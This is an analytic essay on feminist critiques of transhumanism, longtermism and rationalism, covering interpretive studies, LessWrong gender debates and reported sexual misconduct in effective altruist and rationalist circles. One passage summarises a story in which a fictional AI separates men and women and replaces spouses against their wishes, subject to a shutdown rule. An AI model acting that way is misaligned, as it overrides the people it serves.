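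The usual objection to this line of argument is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the evidence, and the dream is no reason to reject it. Similarly, a forecast about AI might come from a man who is anxious about femininity and still be correct.

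The critics can reply that knowing where an idea came from helps people decide what to check. The results of a drug trial may well be right even if the drug's maker paid for it, but a careful doctor will check them more closely. This reply is strongest where evidence is scarce, as it often is with the far future. It is also stronger for goals than for predictions, because whether humanity should aim to settle the galaxies depends partly on whose interests that would serve, whereas the structure of benzene is the same whoever benefits from it.

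The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that values can properly guide research, provided they do not decide the answer in advance. By that standard, transhumanists should be able to discover that people would be worse off without bodies, and their critics should be able to discover that people would be better off without them.

### Money and persuasion

Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movements have great influence, especially in the technology industry. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), who summarised their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists eight current and former billionaires from it, all men, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen. The eight have together put tens of billions of dollars into the movements.

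In an interview with Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, Gebru said that technological progress has no natural course and depends on "who is getting the resources to execute on what imagination". Her main example was the car. A few people imagined it as the normal way to travel, and everyone else then had to learn to drive and put up with new roads through their neighbourhoods. She contrasted it with the bus, which an old woman with a cane can board as she is. Gebru's grandmother spoke only Tigrinya and could not read or write, and Gebru asked why technology should not suit her grandmother as she was. Gebru blamed rich people and empires, and hardly mentioned gender.

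Many people in the communities would say that their ideas spread because they are convincing. Torres, a former longtermist, told Truthdig that the movement had once struggled to interest the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence. Both later came to share the concern, and neither needed the movement's money. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and wonders whether some scientists want to feel important. The rapid improvement of AI seems a likelier explanation. The women in the New York University survey also found the principles of effective altruism as appealing as the men did. Brennan thinks that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about a question of fact, whether AI might wipe out humanity within decades.

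Still, an argument can persuade only the people who hear it. Funders pay for the fellowships, institutes and salaries that give some arguments full-time defenders, while equally good arguments may have none. Brennan also grants that people who talk mostly to others like themselves can easily overlook their own controversial assumptions. So the ideas could have won people over on their merits while facing much less competition than they should have.

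### What Gebru and Torres say about AGI and sexism

Gebru and Torres make a related argument against artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that the drive to build AGI descends from eugenics through transhumanism, citing the writings of leading figures in AGI, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected an indirect link to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one. She pointed to Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI and also wrote a cosmist manifesto.

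Sexism is one of several prejudices that Gebru and Torres attribute to the movements. Torres told Truthdig that once one looks for "racism, ableism, sexism, xenophobia, classism and so on", they "pop up everywhere". Torres then gave examples concerning race and disability, citing longtermists who cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ, and a book in which the philosopher Peter Singer defends infanticide for some disabled babies. In the same conversation, Gebru complained of "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". In a social media post about Bengio, Gebru wrote that the "fathers and godfathers" of AI are all men.

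Torres's account of leaving longtermism comes closest to standpoint theory. Torres said the most embarrassing reason for leaving was starting to read scholars who "weren't white men" and finding that they made the longtermists' vision look impoverished. Torres also found the philosophical arguments about the value of future people weaker than expected, and was alarmed by the history of utopian movements that became violent. It is impossible to know whether the new reading would have been enough without these other reasons.

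Because Gebru and Torres rely so heavily on the ancestry of ideas, the genetic fallacy is a bigger problem for them than for Harding or Longino. Many respectable ideas have disreputable ancestors, and the eugenicists' interest in transhumanism does not show that AGI is a bad goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* also warns that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres may treat their targets as "more homogenous and congruent" than they are. But Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot design proper safety tests for a system that is meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not be used for. That argument does not depend on ancestry, and it would be just as good if women had invented AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among those who question the motives and values behind claims about AGI.

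### A weak version and a strong one

The feminist argument can lead to two different conclusions. The weaker one is that a group missing some perspectives is more likely to overlook things. The stronger one is that the group's ideas are masculine, and therefore suspect no matter who holds them.

Longino's account of criticism and Agarwal's work on forests support the weak version. The strong version has a long history. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Virginia Woolf's 1938 remark that science "is a man, a father and infected too", and places Code near the same end of the spectrum. Lloyd and Keller provide much of the material for the strong version, but neither wanted to give up on reason or science.

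If the weak version of the argument is right, a group can improve by bringing in women and listening to them. But recruiting women who want the same future as the men won't help if the strong version is right.

The strong version is also much harder to test. When a woman agrees with a supposedly masculine idea, defenders of the strong version can always say that she has absorbed masculine values. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what makes an idea masculine, apart from the fact that men like it. Many feminist philosophers reject the strong version because they doubt that praising "feminine" ways of thinking does much for women who would rather not have to be feminine. Calling reason and control masculine also repeats the stereotype that Lloyd was criticising.

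### The wish to abolish ageing

Many transhumanists want to end ageing. Torres describes longtermists imagining that they could tell a well-behaved AGI to "cure aging" and that it would do so after about a minute's thought. Ending ageing is a good test case because the idea is specific and most people have some view about growing old.

If the weak version is right, mostly male groups that want to end ageing will tend to neglect the parts of ageing that affect women most. Menopause is a likely example, since the ovaries age decades before most other organs. Others are the extra years women spend in poor health, despite living longer than men, and the unpaid care of elderly relatives, most of which women do. Groups with more women but the same training and funding should raise these subjects sooner and more often, even if they are just as keen on ending ageing.

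The weak version would be wrong about this case if mixed groups neglected the same subjects, or if the mostly male groups had covered them well. It would be partly wrong if the neglect came from people's professions, for instance if engineers forgot about carers and nurses did not, regardless of sex.

The strong version implies that people want to abolish ageing because they want control over the body and dislike depending on others. If so, abolishing ageing should attract men more than women and, within each sex, appeal most to people who value control and detachment. The strong version would be less plausible if women were just as enthusiastic, or if supporters mainly had ordinary reasons, such as not wanting their mothers to get dementia. Simone de Beauvoir, an influential feminist, is an awkward case for it. At the end of her 1964 book about her mother's death, she called death an unjustifiable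 violation, even for someone who accepts it. But one writer is little evidence about women in general, and Beauvoir was writing about death rather than ageing.

Even a large difference between men and women would not show that the wish to end ageing is a mistake, since men might be too eager for control or women too ready to accept decline. To cast doubt on the wish, the critics would have to show that the case for ending ageing depends on a masculine love of control. That looks difficult, because the basic case is that ageing causes much illness and most deaths. The common objections to ending ageing, such as that dictators would never die and that only the rich could afford treatment, do not depend on masculinity either.

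## What readings of texts, images and debates have found

A systematic reading of many texts and pictures is better evidence of a movement's ideals than a single remark by Beauvoir. Scholars have studied transhumanists' talks and books, pictures of cyborgs, and plans for meeting aliens. Rationalists have also left a long written record of their arguments about women. Such readings can reveal the assumptions behind a text, but they are weaker evidence of how common an attitude is, and weaker still of what causes it.

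### How an interpretive study works

Interpretive researchers start by choosing what to read, ideally by a rule that includes cases that don't fit their argument as well as ones that do. Some then code the material, which means assigning each item to categories such as "male figure" or "erotic pose" and counting the results. If a second person codes the same items separately and gets similar results, the categories probably don't depend on one reader's judgment. Other researchers do a close reading, taking a few passages and working out what the wording assumes and how it affects people. With either method, they need to ask whether a rival reading would explain the material just as well.

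Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, studied the civilian experts who devised American nuclear strategy, nearly all of them men. In 1984 she was one of ten women among 48 college teachers at a summer workshop that these experts taught. She then spent a year at their university centre, attending lectures, talking with analysts and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training. In a shorter version of the study, Cohn says she wanted to understand how "sane men of goodwill" could reach such irrational results.

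The experts spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and called human deaths "collateral damage". They also used sexual language, with lecturers discussing "deep penetration" and promising "more bang for the buck". Other images were domestic. Submarine crews, for example, called the compartment that held their nuclear missiles "the Christmas tree farm". Physicists had talked about the bomb as a baby since the 1940s, and Edward Teller sent a telegram that read "It's a boy" when the hydrogen bomb worked in 1952.

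Cohn warns against concluding that sexual anxiety drove the arms race, because the men had taken their imagery from a wider culture and it need not reveal their motives. She asks instead what the language did for the people who used it. For example, a naval officer invited visitors to "pat the missile". Cohn reads the patting as a kind of sexual possession, which would mean that the weapons' power attracted the experts. But she also points out that people pat babies and dogs, so patting may have made the missile seem harmless and eased the experts' fear.

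Her best evidence comes from what happened when she changed how she spoke. When she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used their jargon, they gave her long, detailed answers, but she could no longer express her own concerns, since the vocabulary didn't include the word "peace". She also became less afraid of nuclear war. Women enjoyed the jargon as much as men did, and doves as much as hawks. This suggests a masculinist culture, whose norms anyone can adopt, more than something peculiar to men.

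Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, describes the same thing happening to her. She first read Cohn at about nineteen, in an all-women class, and took the essay partly as a challenge to master the language and beat the boys at it. Years later, as a nuclear scholar, she noticed that she got annoyed when outsiders, some of them women, recoiled from the jargon and went quiet. She still considers it an open question whether sanitised language makes officials more willing to use nuclear weapons.

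Cohn didn't count how often the experts used each kind of image, and she had no comparison group. Surgeons also use dry language about terrible things, and may need to. Her study therefore can't separate the effect of a masculinist culture from the effect of learning any expert jargon.

### Six hundred pictures of the posthuman

For *Transhumanist Visuality*, a doctoral thesis at Auckland University of Technology, Frommherz (2016) collected about 1,000 images from the internet between 2008 and 2014 and coded 600 of them. The images included cyborgs, robots, enhanced bodies and medical visualisations. She could assign a gender to the figures in about four-fifths of the images, and she recorded whether each figure was conventionally masculine, conventionally feminine or partly androgynous.

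| | Conventional | Partly androgynous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 14.2% | 22.3% | 36.5% |
| Female | 23.7% | 13.0% | 36.7% |

A further 5 percent of the images showed fully androgynous figures. Male and female figures were almost equally common, so counting them alone would not have revealed a problem.

In the images Frommherz coded, men predominated in those showing godlike superiority and physical power, and they usually faced the viewer. Women predominated in images of vanity, fashion and eroticism, and were often turned at an angle as bodies to be looked at. Of the 154 images coded as erotic, 152 included feminine bodies and 24 included masculine ones. Even a female robot with a smashed face had ideal proportions. Frommherz concludes that femininity in these pictures was "asset, not essence", a feature the artist could add to a machine like any other part.

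These figures are less precise than they look. The thesis gives the share of erotic images as 25.7 percent in one chapter and 28.2 percent in another. Frommherz also chose the images herself, partly based on themes she had already noticed, and left out pornography and some large series of erotic cyborg art.

More importantly, she treated who made the images as mostly irrelevant. Many came from searches for words such as "cyborg", and some came from contests in which people used software to turn film stars such as Kate Beckinsale into machines. The people who made these pictures needn't have had any views on posthuman life. The study is therefore good evidence about what the public sees when it looks up transhumanism, but much weaker evidence about transhumanists. It also lacks a matching sample of, say, car advertisements or superhero comics, so we can't tell whether these pictures are more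 sexist than the rest of popular culture.

### The man who gives birth to himself

*Imagining Techno-Transcendence* (Hoyle, 2024), a doctoral thesis in sociology at Lancaster University, looks more directly at transhumanists. Hoyle had planned to observe transhumanist conferences in the United States, partly under cover, but the pandemic made that impossible, so she turned to close reading. Her material includes a 2005 TED talk by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a video in which Elon Musk presents the brain implants of his company Neuralink, a magazine profile of Nick Bostrom, and several novels, films and television series.

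Hoyle follows one character throughout, the "tech futurist", a heroic and seemingly self-made man who speaks for a future supposedly already on its way. She traces him back to the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, whose experiments depended on gentlemen as credible witnesses. Audiences for a TED talk or a Neuralink video are likewise invited to witness a demonstration, and in her view this makes an imagined future feel real.

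Hoyle also reads mind uploading as a fantasy of being born again without a mother, whereas most people take it as a fantasy of having no body. She finds the same motif in *RoboCop* and *Demolition Man*, where technology brings a male hero back to life, and in the comedy series *Upload*. She therefore thinks transhumanists are imagining a future in which a white, able-bodied man remains the standard, rather than one without gender.

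The reading is ingenious, and it makes sense of some odd recurring scenes. But Hoyle picked material in which she could recognise the tech futurist, so she was bound to find him there. Several of her examples are by people outside the movement, such as the novelist Jeanette Winterson and the screenwriter Russell T. Davies. Hoyle includes them because ideas move between transhumanism and the wider culture. That is a fair reason, but Kurzweil may not share the faults she finds in Winterson's novel.

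A simpler possible explanation for uploading's appeal is that people of either sex don't want to die or lose the people they love. Hoyle does little to weigh this against her own explanation, because she considers it unproductive to ask why some women hold transhumanist ideas. That question is one of the most useful for testing a claim about masculinity.

MacFarlane's *The Techno-centred Imagination* (2018) draws on 24 months of observing, interviewing and surveying people who advocate technological enhancement. It offers a rival account, explaining their outlook by an extreme faith in technology inherited from the Enlightenment. Hoyle objects that treating transhumanism as a social movement, as MacFarlane does, flatters "a group of white men" investing in their own immortality and hides how power works among them. MacFarlane had the fieldwork that Hoyle lost, but his questions weren't about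 gender. A study that asked her questions with his access would be more convincing than either.

### Adam before Eve

Hoyle connects the motherless man with the all-male world of the medieval clergy. The historian David Noble had made a similar argument at greater length in *A World Without Women* (1992), which traced the exclusion of women from Western science to the celibate clergy who ran the early universities. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argued that Western inventors had long been pursuing a religious goal. Medieval monks came to believe that the useful arts could help to restore the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble follows this hope through to nuclear weapons, space travel, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

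An appendix, "A Masculine Millennium", deals with gender. The monks hoped to recover the perfection of Adam, whom God made before Eve, and they pursued it in communities without women. On this account, a technologist who dreams of a pure mind in an immortal body has inherited the ideal of a world without women, whether or not he believes in God.

Noble's critics doubt that religion drove the development of technology. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that people wanted better technology anyway and justified it afterwards in Christian terms so that their neighbours would not suspect them of worldliness or magic. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, In Trust's review, praises the history but says that Noble sometimes strains to fit everything into his pattern.

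China is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Noble's thesis, because Chinese inventors led the world in many technologies for centuries without any doctrine of Adam's fall. Noble could reply that he is explaining the West's peculiar hopes for technology and that people can invent things for other reasons. That reply is reasonable, but it reduces his thesis to a claim about how some men talked, which may have had little effect on what they built.

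### Aliens who behave like generals

Szocik and Abylkasymova (2023), in *Feminism and gender in thinking about extraterrestrial intelligence*, find a male bias in how scholars prepare for first contact. They say that scholars treat an alien species as a single agent with a single will, often a hostile one, and then apply abstract principles to work out what humanity should do. They criticise, for example, a proposed "passive protocol", under which humanity would not respond to a signal in case the aliens are dangerous or mistake the reply for a threat.

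They suggest that aliens, like people, would probably disagree among themselves. Leaders have started most human wars, while peasants, slaves and women had little say, so a visitor who knew only our generals would misjudge us. This useful correction applies equally to writers on existential risk who treat "humanity" as one decision-maker.

The evidence that the bias is male is much weaker. Szocik and Abylkasymova discuss a handful of papers without sampling systematically or comparing male and female authors. They concede that the passive protocol is very rational and probably advisable. Caution also has an obvious explanation unrelated to gender, since nobody knows what aliens want and a mistake could be fatal.

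They rely mainly on thought experiments. In one, an alien society that women have always dominated has little interest in conquest. This result follows from their assumption that women are closer to an ethic of care and men to an ethic of power. They acknowledge that any list of feminine traits risks repeating the stereotypes of a sexist culture. They ultimately prefer to imagine aliens with no gender, and they suggest that gestation outside the body might help a species become genderless.

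### LessWrong argues about women

The rationalists' debates are a different sort of evidence because women in the community took part and their posts are public. In July 2009 a user called Alicorn, one of the few women who posted often on LessWrong, published "Sayeth the Girl". She objected to comments that discussed attractive women as something for male readers to obtain, like money or status. She wanted people to think about how they were describing women, but she wasn't asking for censorship.

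Other members responded with their own posts within days. In "Of Exclusionary Speech and Gender Politics", Yudkowsky suggested that what people call objectification often bothers them because the speaker seems to be addressing a group that excludes them. In "The Nature of Offense", Wei Dai, another prominent member, proposed that people give offence by implying that someone has or deserves low status. Some commenters worried that trying not to offend would stop people from saying true things.

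A critic could say that a woman described a problem and men quickly turned it into a theory. Alicorn had complained that women were treated as prizes, and a theory about closed groups or status can obscure that complaint. A defender could answer that rationalists try to work out the mechanism behind everything, and that Yudkowsky's theory leads to the practical advice that men should write as if women were reading. Both descriptions fit the posts. The exchange is poor evidence that the community ignored women, though it shows that a woman had to raise the matter herself.

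Three years later another member, daenerys, invited women on the site to send her anonymous accounts, which she published as a series called "LW Women". The posts covered growing up as a girl, the atmosphere on LessWrong, creepy behaviour and misogyny. Daenerys warned readers that she didn't and couldn't agree with everything in them, because some contributors argued opposite sides.

Seven women contributed. The site's 2011 census had counted about 90 women, and many more must have read the site without answering the census. Their accounts can show that certain experiences occurred and that women on the site disagreed about them, but not how typical any account was. Quoting only the angriest contributor, or only the most contented, would misrepresent the group.

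### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Yudkowsky published the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" in January 2009, in a series about what a good future would be like. A married man wakes up in a strange room with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. A wizened figure, who speaks for a newly built AI, explains that the AI has cured disease and ageing and moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus. It has calculated that men and women can't make each other as happy as they could be, so it has created an ideal companion for each person. The man is appalled to have lost his wife. The AI's programmer gave it a rule that it must be destroyed if enough people want it dead, and so many do that this is about to happen.

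A feminist critic could point out that the story is told from a man's point of view, that his wife never appears, and that the only woman present was built to please him. The plot also relies on the old joke that men are from Mars and women are from Venus. Of the many ways an AI might almost get human happiness right, Yudkowsky chose one in which men receive perfect girlfriends, perhaps because he expected it to tempt his readers.

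The title supports a different reading. Yudkowsky presents this world as a failure to show that an AI could respect nearly everything people value and still ruin their lives by leaving out one thing, in this case the bond between people who weren't designed for each other. In "Interpersonal Entanglement", an essay from the same week, he argued against giving people made-to-order partners and preferred that men and women change enough to make each other happier. The women on Venus also get ideal companions, so the arrangement is symmetrical, at least in principle.

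Yudkowsky is plainly right about the moral of the story, but that doesn't refute the critic, whose reading concerns the story's assumptions. A man may sincerely condemn a world of artificial girlfriends and still find it natural to describe that world through a man's eyes. Some of the first commenters said the failed utopia sounded rather good, which suggests that Yudkowsky understood what would appeal to his readers.

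### Transhumanists who want gender to be optional

Some transhumanists want to use technology to free people from gender. In *Postgenderism*, a paper for their think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the Canadian writer George Dvorsky and James Hughes (2008) call gender "an arbitrary and unnecessary limitation on human potential". They expect drugs, genetic technology and changes to the brain to free people from gendered traits they didn't choose. Assisted reproduction would let people of any sex have children together, and artificial wombs would make pregnancy unnecessary.

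The paper argues that masculine and feminine traits should remain options open to anyone, rather than calling for everyone to become androgynous. It revises an earlier version that had drawn criticism, including the complaint that it was typically male to see gender as something to overcome.

This fits poorly with the view that transhumanists simply want to preserve men's dominance, and it is close to what some feminists have wanted. In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone argued that women would not be free until technology relieved them of childbearing. The aliens whom Szocik and Abylkasymova hold up as an inspiration might have abolished gender in the same way. Yet Cohn and Hoyle treat men's dreams of birth without women as a wish to take over women's power to give life. The artificial womb thus supports opposite readings, and which is right depends less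 on the technology than on who would control it and whether women could still choose pregnancy.

Transhumanists also disagree with each other about gender. IEET's *Posthuman Gender* contrasts Dvorsky and Hughes, who think biology matters a great deal and has to be changed, with Martine Rothblatt, who bases her case on individual rights and the principle that "reason trumps biology". Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, doubts the premises of postgenderism. In *Is postgenderism desirable?* (2011), he objects that natural selection produced the sexes and that "accidental" is the wrong word for the result.

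### Women who shaped transhumanism

Natasha Vita-More wrote a transhuman manifesto in the early 1980s, before Max More launched Extropianism. She later became president of the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' main organisation. She and More, her husband, edited *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), a standard anthology. Her best-known design, "Primo Posthuman", is an upgradeable replacement body whose advertised features include the ability to change gender.

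Frommherz concludes that Vita-More's public image follows ordinary norms of beauty and success despite her philosophy of radical self-transformation. She points to Vita-More's slim, toned body, look of lasting youth and polished career profile. This is a fair criticism of the photographs, but it has little bearing on Vita-More's designs. Frommherz herself objects when posthuman women are treated as bodies to look at, so she should be wary of judging Vita-More's ideas by her figure.

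Rothblatt, a transgender woman, is a lawyer and entrepreneur who helped found the company behind Sirius satellite radio and then started a biotechnology firm. Her book *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995) argues that sorting babies into two sexes is as arbitrary as sorting people by race. In *We Are Not Our Genitals* (2009), she looks forward to "a rainbow spectrum of gender selected at will". She later extended the argument to the whole body, reasoning that if identity doesn't depend on genitals, it need not depend on flesh either, and a mind could continue in a computer. Her foundation commissioned a talking robot head modelled on her wife, Bina, which fits a wish to keep a loved one at least as well as a fantasy of male rebirth.

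Hoyle argues that Rothblatt, like Winterson and Davies in their fiction, borrows the story of a person trapped in the wrong body to explain transhumanism to people who aren't transgender, and that this understates the variety of transgender lives. This is a serious criticism of how Rothblatt argues, but it shows that her ideas are masculine only if one already believes that wanting to leave the body is a male wish.

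Two prominent women rule out any account in which men alone invented transhumanism and women only followed, but they don't change the movement's gender ratio or show how it treats other women.

### What selective quotation can hide

*Overcoming Gender* (Dvorsky, 2008) argues for escaping gender. It opens by saying that males and females are "profoundly different" in mind as well as body and that the differences are innate, but the next paragraph calls a person's gender "an imposition". Quoted alone, the opening could make Dvorsky sound like an opponent of feminism.

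In *Should human beings have sex*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow says the most efficient way to spare children the limits of their sex would be to ensure that "only girl children are born". He doesn't recommend this, but follows the logic of human enhancement to a conclusion that most of its supporters would dislike, to make them say whether they think some features of the normal human body should be left alone.

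People who dispute the critics can also read selectively. Someone could mock Cohn by repeating her remarks about phallic missiles and omitting her statement that she liked many of the strategists and found them unusually decent. Cannon wrote down his objections to postgenderism while reading the introduction to Dvorsky and Hughes's paper, and he acknowledges that they answer some of them later in the paper.

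Choosing whole texts selectively can also mislead. A defender who cites "Postgenderism" as the transhumanist view of gender has picked two authors from a large movement, just as Hoyle picked the talks and films in which her hero appears. A better study of the rationalists might take every LessWrong post about relationships from a given year, remove the authors' names, and have two people code how each post describes men and women. The coders could then do the same for a general-interest forum with a similar share of male users, to see whether LessWrong differs.

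## Reports of sexual misconduct and the replies to them

LessWrong's archives record how members wrote about women, but the main evidence of how some men treated women in person is what the women later told journalists or posted online. Most of it is allegation, though in a few cases the accused man or his organisation has admitted something, and in a few an outside investigator has reached a finding. Such reports can show that harms and failures occurred, but not how common they are, because women with nothing to report have no reason to contact a journalist.

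### Accounts before 2023

Kathy Forth, who had been active in rationalist and EA groups for years, died by suicide in 2018. She attributed much of her suffering to sexual harassment and assault in the two communities and accused several people.

People were still arguing about Forth's accusations four years later. In late 2022 a 22-year-old student called Maya wrote on the EA Forum that prominent members had disparaged Forth and denied her claims. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that some of the accusations were false and that he had strong evidence from several credible sources but preferred not to publish it. Several people who had known Forth agreed with him, though they thought she had sincerely believed what she wrote. Another commenter pointed out that, according to Forth's own note, her complaints had led organisers to ban one person from EA events. After hearing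 Alexander's explanation in private, Maya wrote that people had put more effort into checking the claims than she had realised.

Outsiders can't tell which of the accusations were true, because the evidence remains private. The case still affects how people in these communities react to new accusations. Some remember a dead woman whom strangers mocked on Reddit, and others remember innocent people who might have lost their reputations. Alexander suspected that others who knew the facts had kept quiet for fear of seeming not to believe victims.

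Keerthana Gopalakrishnan's post about a hostile culture also appeared that autumn. She told TIME that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to recruit her into "polycules", groups linked by polyamorous relationships, in which partners agree that each may have others. She said they shamed her for preferring monogamy when she declined. One commenter on her post called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and another thought it would "pollute the epistemic environment", or make the community worse at reasoning. She had the post taken down and put it on her own website. Some readers suspected censorship because only a bare notice was left in its place.

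### What seven women told TIME

For an investigation published on 3 February 2023, a TIME reporter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The reporter checked their accounts with other people involved, with friends the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time. These methods are sound, but they are better for confirming that a woman told the same story early on than for establishing what happened in private. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad.

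The accounts vary widely in seriousness. One woman met a speaker at an EA-affiliated conference while she was an undergraduate. After she answered his probability questions correctly, he invited her to dinner. He asked her age and quickly suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship. She agreed to date him and later felt that she was "being sucked into a cult". He had held significant roles at two EA-aligned organisations. She didn't accuse him of assault, but the difference in age and power makes the story troubling.

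Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, described a dinner in New York in 2018 at which a prominent man in AI argued that "pedophilic relationships" between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. She was 22 and still in college, and he was nearly twice her age. Joseph felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it. Another woman, who had dated the same man some years earlier, alleged that he had once tried to begin a sexual act on her while she was asleep. The article doesn't name him.

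One of the unnamed men later came forward. A woman had said that an influential figure in EA, who steered promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn that she would be staying in his home, and that when she arrived he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. On 20 February 2023 Cotton-Barratt (2023) wrote in *A statement and an apology* that he was the man described and that the events were more than five years old. He was then on the board of EV UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He resigned, and a law firm investigated, as the EV US Board and EV UK Board reported in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, said that the woman had told her about him in 2021, and that he had apologised to the woman after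 Wise spoke to him. In 2025 he wrote of his "mistakes around attraction/power dynamics".

### The house in San Francisco

TIME's longest account is about the Victorian house where effective altruists, AI researchers and rationalists lived together. A man and a woman ran it, signing the lease and managing the rent. In late 2021 the man's ex-girlfriend, who said she had met him at an EA conference, accused him of sexual misconduct. She told the female co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her own bed without her consent. The co-leader told other residents and recommended that he step down. Both women say the residents then turned against the co-leader.

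The residents discussed what to do in a shared document, where some tried to estimate the probability that they were living with someone who had done something horrible. They didn't expel him at once. An effective altruist in the house suggested bringing in Aurora Quinn-Elmore, a product manager who had become known for mediating such disputes. She held two or three sessions by video. The co-leader recalled Quinn-Elmore telling them that the worst thing that could happen was the destruction of the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. Quinn-Elmore recommended that both leaders step down, though nobody had accused the woman of sexual misconduct. Only the man stepped down.

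The man rejected both accusations. He said that his former girlfriend made no such complaint in their four years together and raised it only months after a messy breakup. He also said that he and the co-leader had "cuddled a lot" and that she was using the accusations to keep control of the house.

Quinn-Elmore said others had misrepresented her words. She practises restorative justice, in which the people involved talk about how to repair a harm instead of punishing the person who caused it. She often advises against calling the police because she thinks it can retraumatise victims. She said she had recommended that the co-leader leave because others told her the woman was using the allegations to seize power. She said she believed all the women and admitted she hadn't handled any of these situations perfectly.

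In another dispute, Quinn-Elmore was dating a man while she helped handle a claim of sexual coercion against him. She told TIME she didn't regard this as an official mediation. She recommended that he see a coach about consent. The woman who accused him said friends then cut her off in text messages so alike they seemed to follow a template.

The San Francisco police confirmed that the co-leader and the ex-girlfriend had filed reports, but declined to say what action they had taken. Nobody has published a finding on whether the man did what the women allege. The evidence about how the household handled the complaint is much stronger, because the reporter saw the shared document and Quinn-Elmore confirmed her role, her advice about the police and her recommendation that the woman step down too.

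### Bloomberg on the rationalists

Bloomberg followed on 7 March 2023 with an article about Bay Area rationalists and AI-safety researchers. Eight women from all levels of the community described casual misogyny, and five said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. One woman said that a rationalist had introduced her to another man as "perfect ratbait". Another alleged that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. She said that after she confronted him, she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events.

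Joseph, Gopalakrishnan and Rochelle Shen, who used to run a group house, appear in both articles, so Bloomberg's count of eight women and TIME's count of seven overlap. Both articles also describe Joseph's dinner in New York. In Bloomberg's version, the man followed her home, insisted on staying and slept on her living-room floor. Although both outlets interviewed Joseph, Bloomberg placed the man in the rationalist sphere and TIME described him as connected to EA, which makes it hard to say which movement should answer for him.

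Bloomberg also reported that in 2018 two people accused Brent Dill of abusing them during relationships that began or continued when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sexual scenarios. Dill had volunteered and worked for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. A CFAR committee that had already looked into earlier claims about him circulated a summary that largely cleared him, describing him as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and as someone members should see as an ally. After an outcry, CFAR barred Dill from its events and dissolved the committee. It also apologised, calling its own response "terribly inadequate". Bloomberg asked Dill for comment but got no answer. CFAR's apology acknowledged failings in the committee's work but doesn't settle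 every allegation against him.

### A document that circulated at CEA

The best-documented case is from CEA. Frances Lorenz, who helped to organise CEA's conferences, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026) on 27 February 2026. It describes what happened after she was raped in the summer of 2024, in an incident unrelated to her work. That November a colleague whom she calls Riley wrote a long document that described the rape as "sex", speculated about her mental health and mentioned that he had twice asked her out. He sent it to HR, the chief executive, his manager and two other colleagues. At least 11 of CEA's about 50 employees eventually had access to it.

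One recipient secretly told her about the document and read parts of it aloud. The Community Health team, which handles complaints about people in EA, tried to help, but as she understands it, CEA said the matter belonged to HR. For nine months no one in charge acted to protect her. She complained formally in August 2025, and an outside lawyer concluded that Riley had harassed her. CEA kept Riley on and issued a no-contact order, and staff suggested "designated walking paths" to keep the two apart in a shared office. She resigned and appealed to the board. The board's investigator found that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

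The chief executive apologised in a reply to *CEA's response to sexual harassment* on the EA Forum and admitted serious mistakes, including his own. He said Riley had written the document as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had focused on assessing the complaint and keeping it confidential. Fran answered that a document seen by 11 people was hardly confidential. Another commenter thought HR had been right to show it to the chief operating officer and the lawyers, who would have to judge it, and that only Riley had spread it improperly.

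The investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the document as sexual harassment and chosen to ignore it. Fran accepts this and blames negligence and ignorance. Neither investigation was a court proceeding, and the public knows about the investigators' reports only through her. But both investigators were judging a written text, whose contents are much easier to establish than what happened between people in private. The employer also accepted that it had failed her.

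### How the women explain it

The women who spoke to the two magazines thought that features of these communities made misconduct easier to commit and harder to report. In their view, the few women there belong to a network in which work, housing and sex overlap. Men control many of the jobs and grants, and people have a reason to protect men who seem useful to the mission. A woman who complains faces demands for proof until she gives up.

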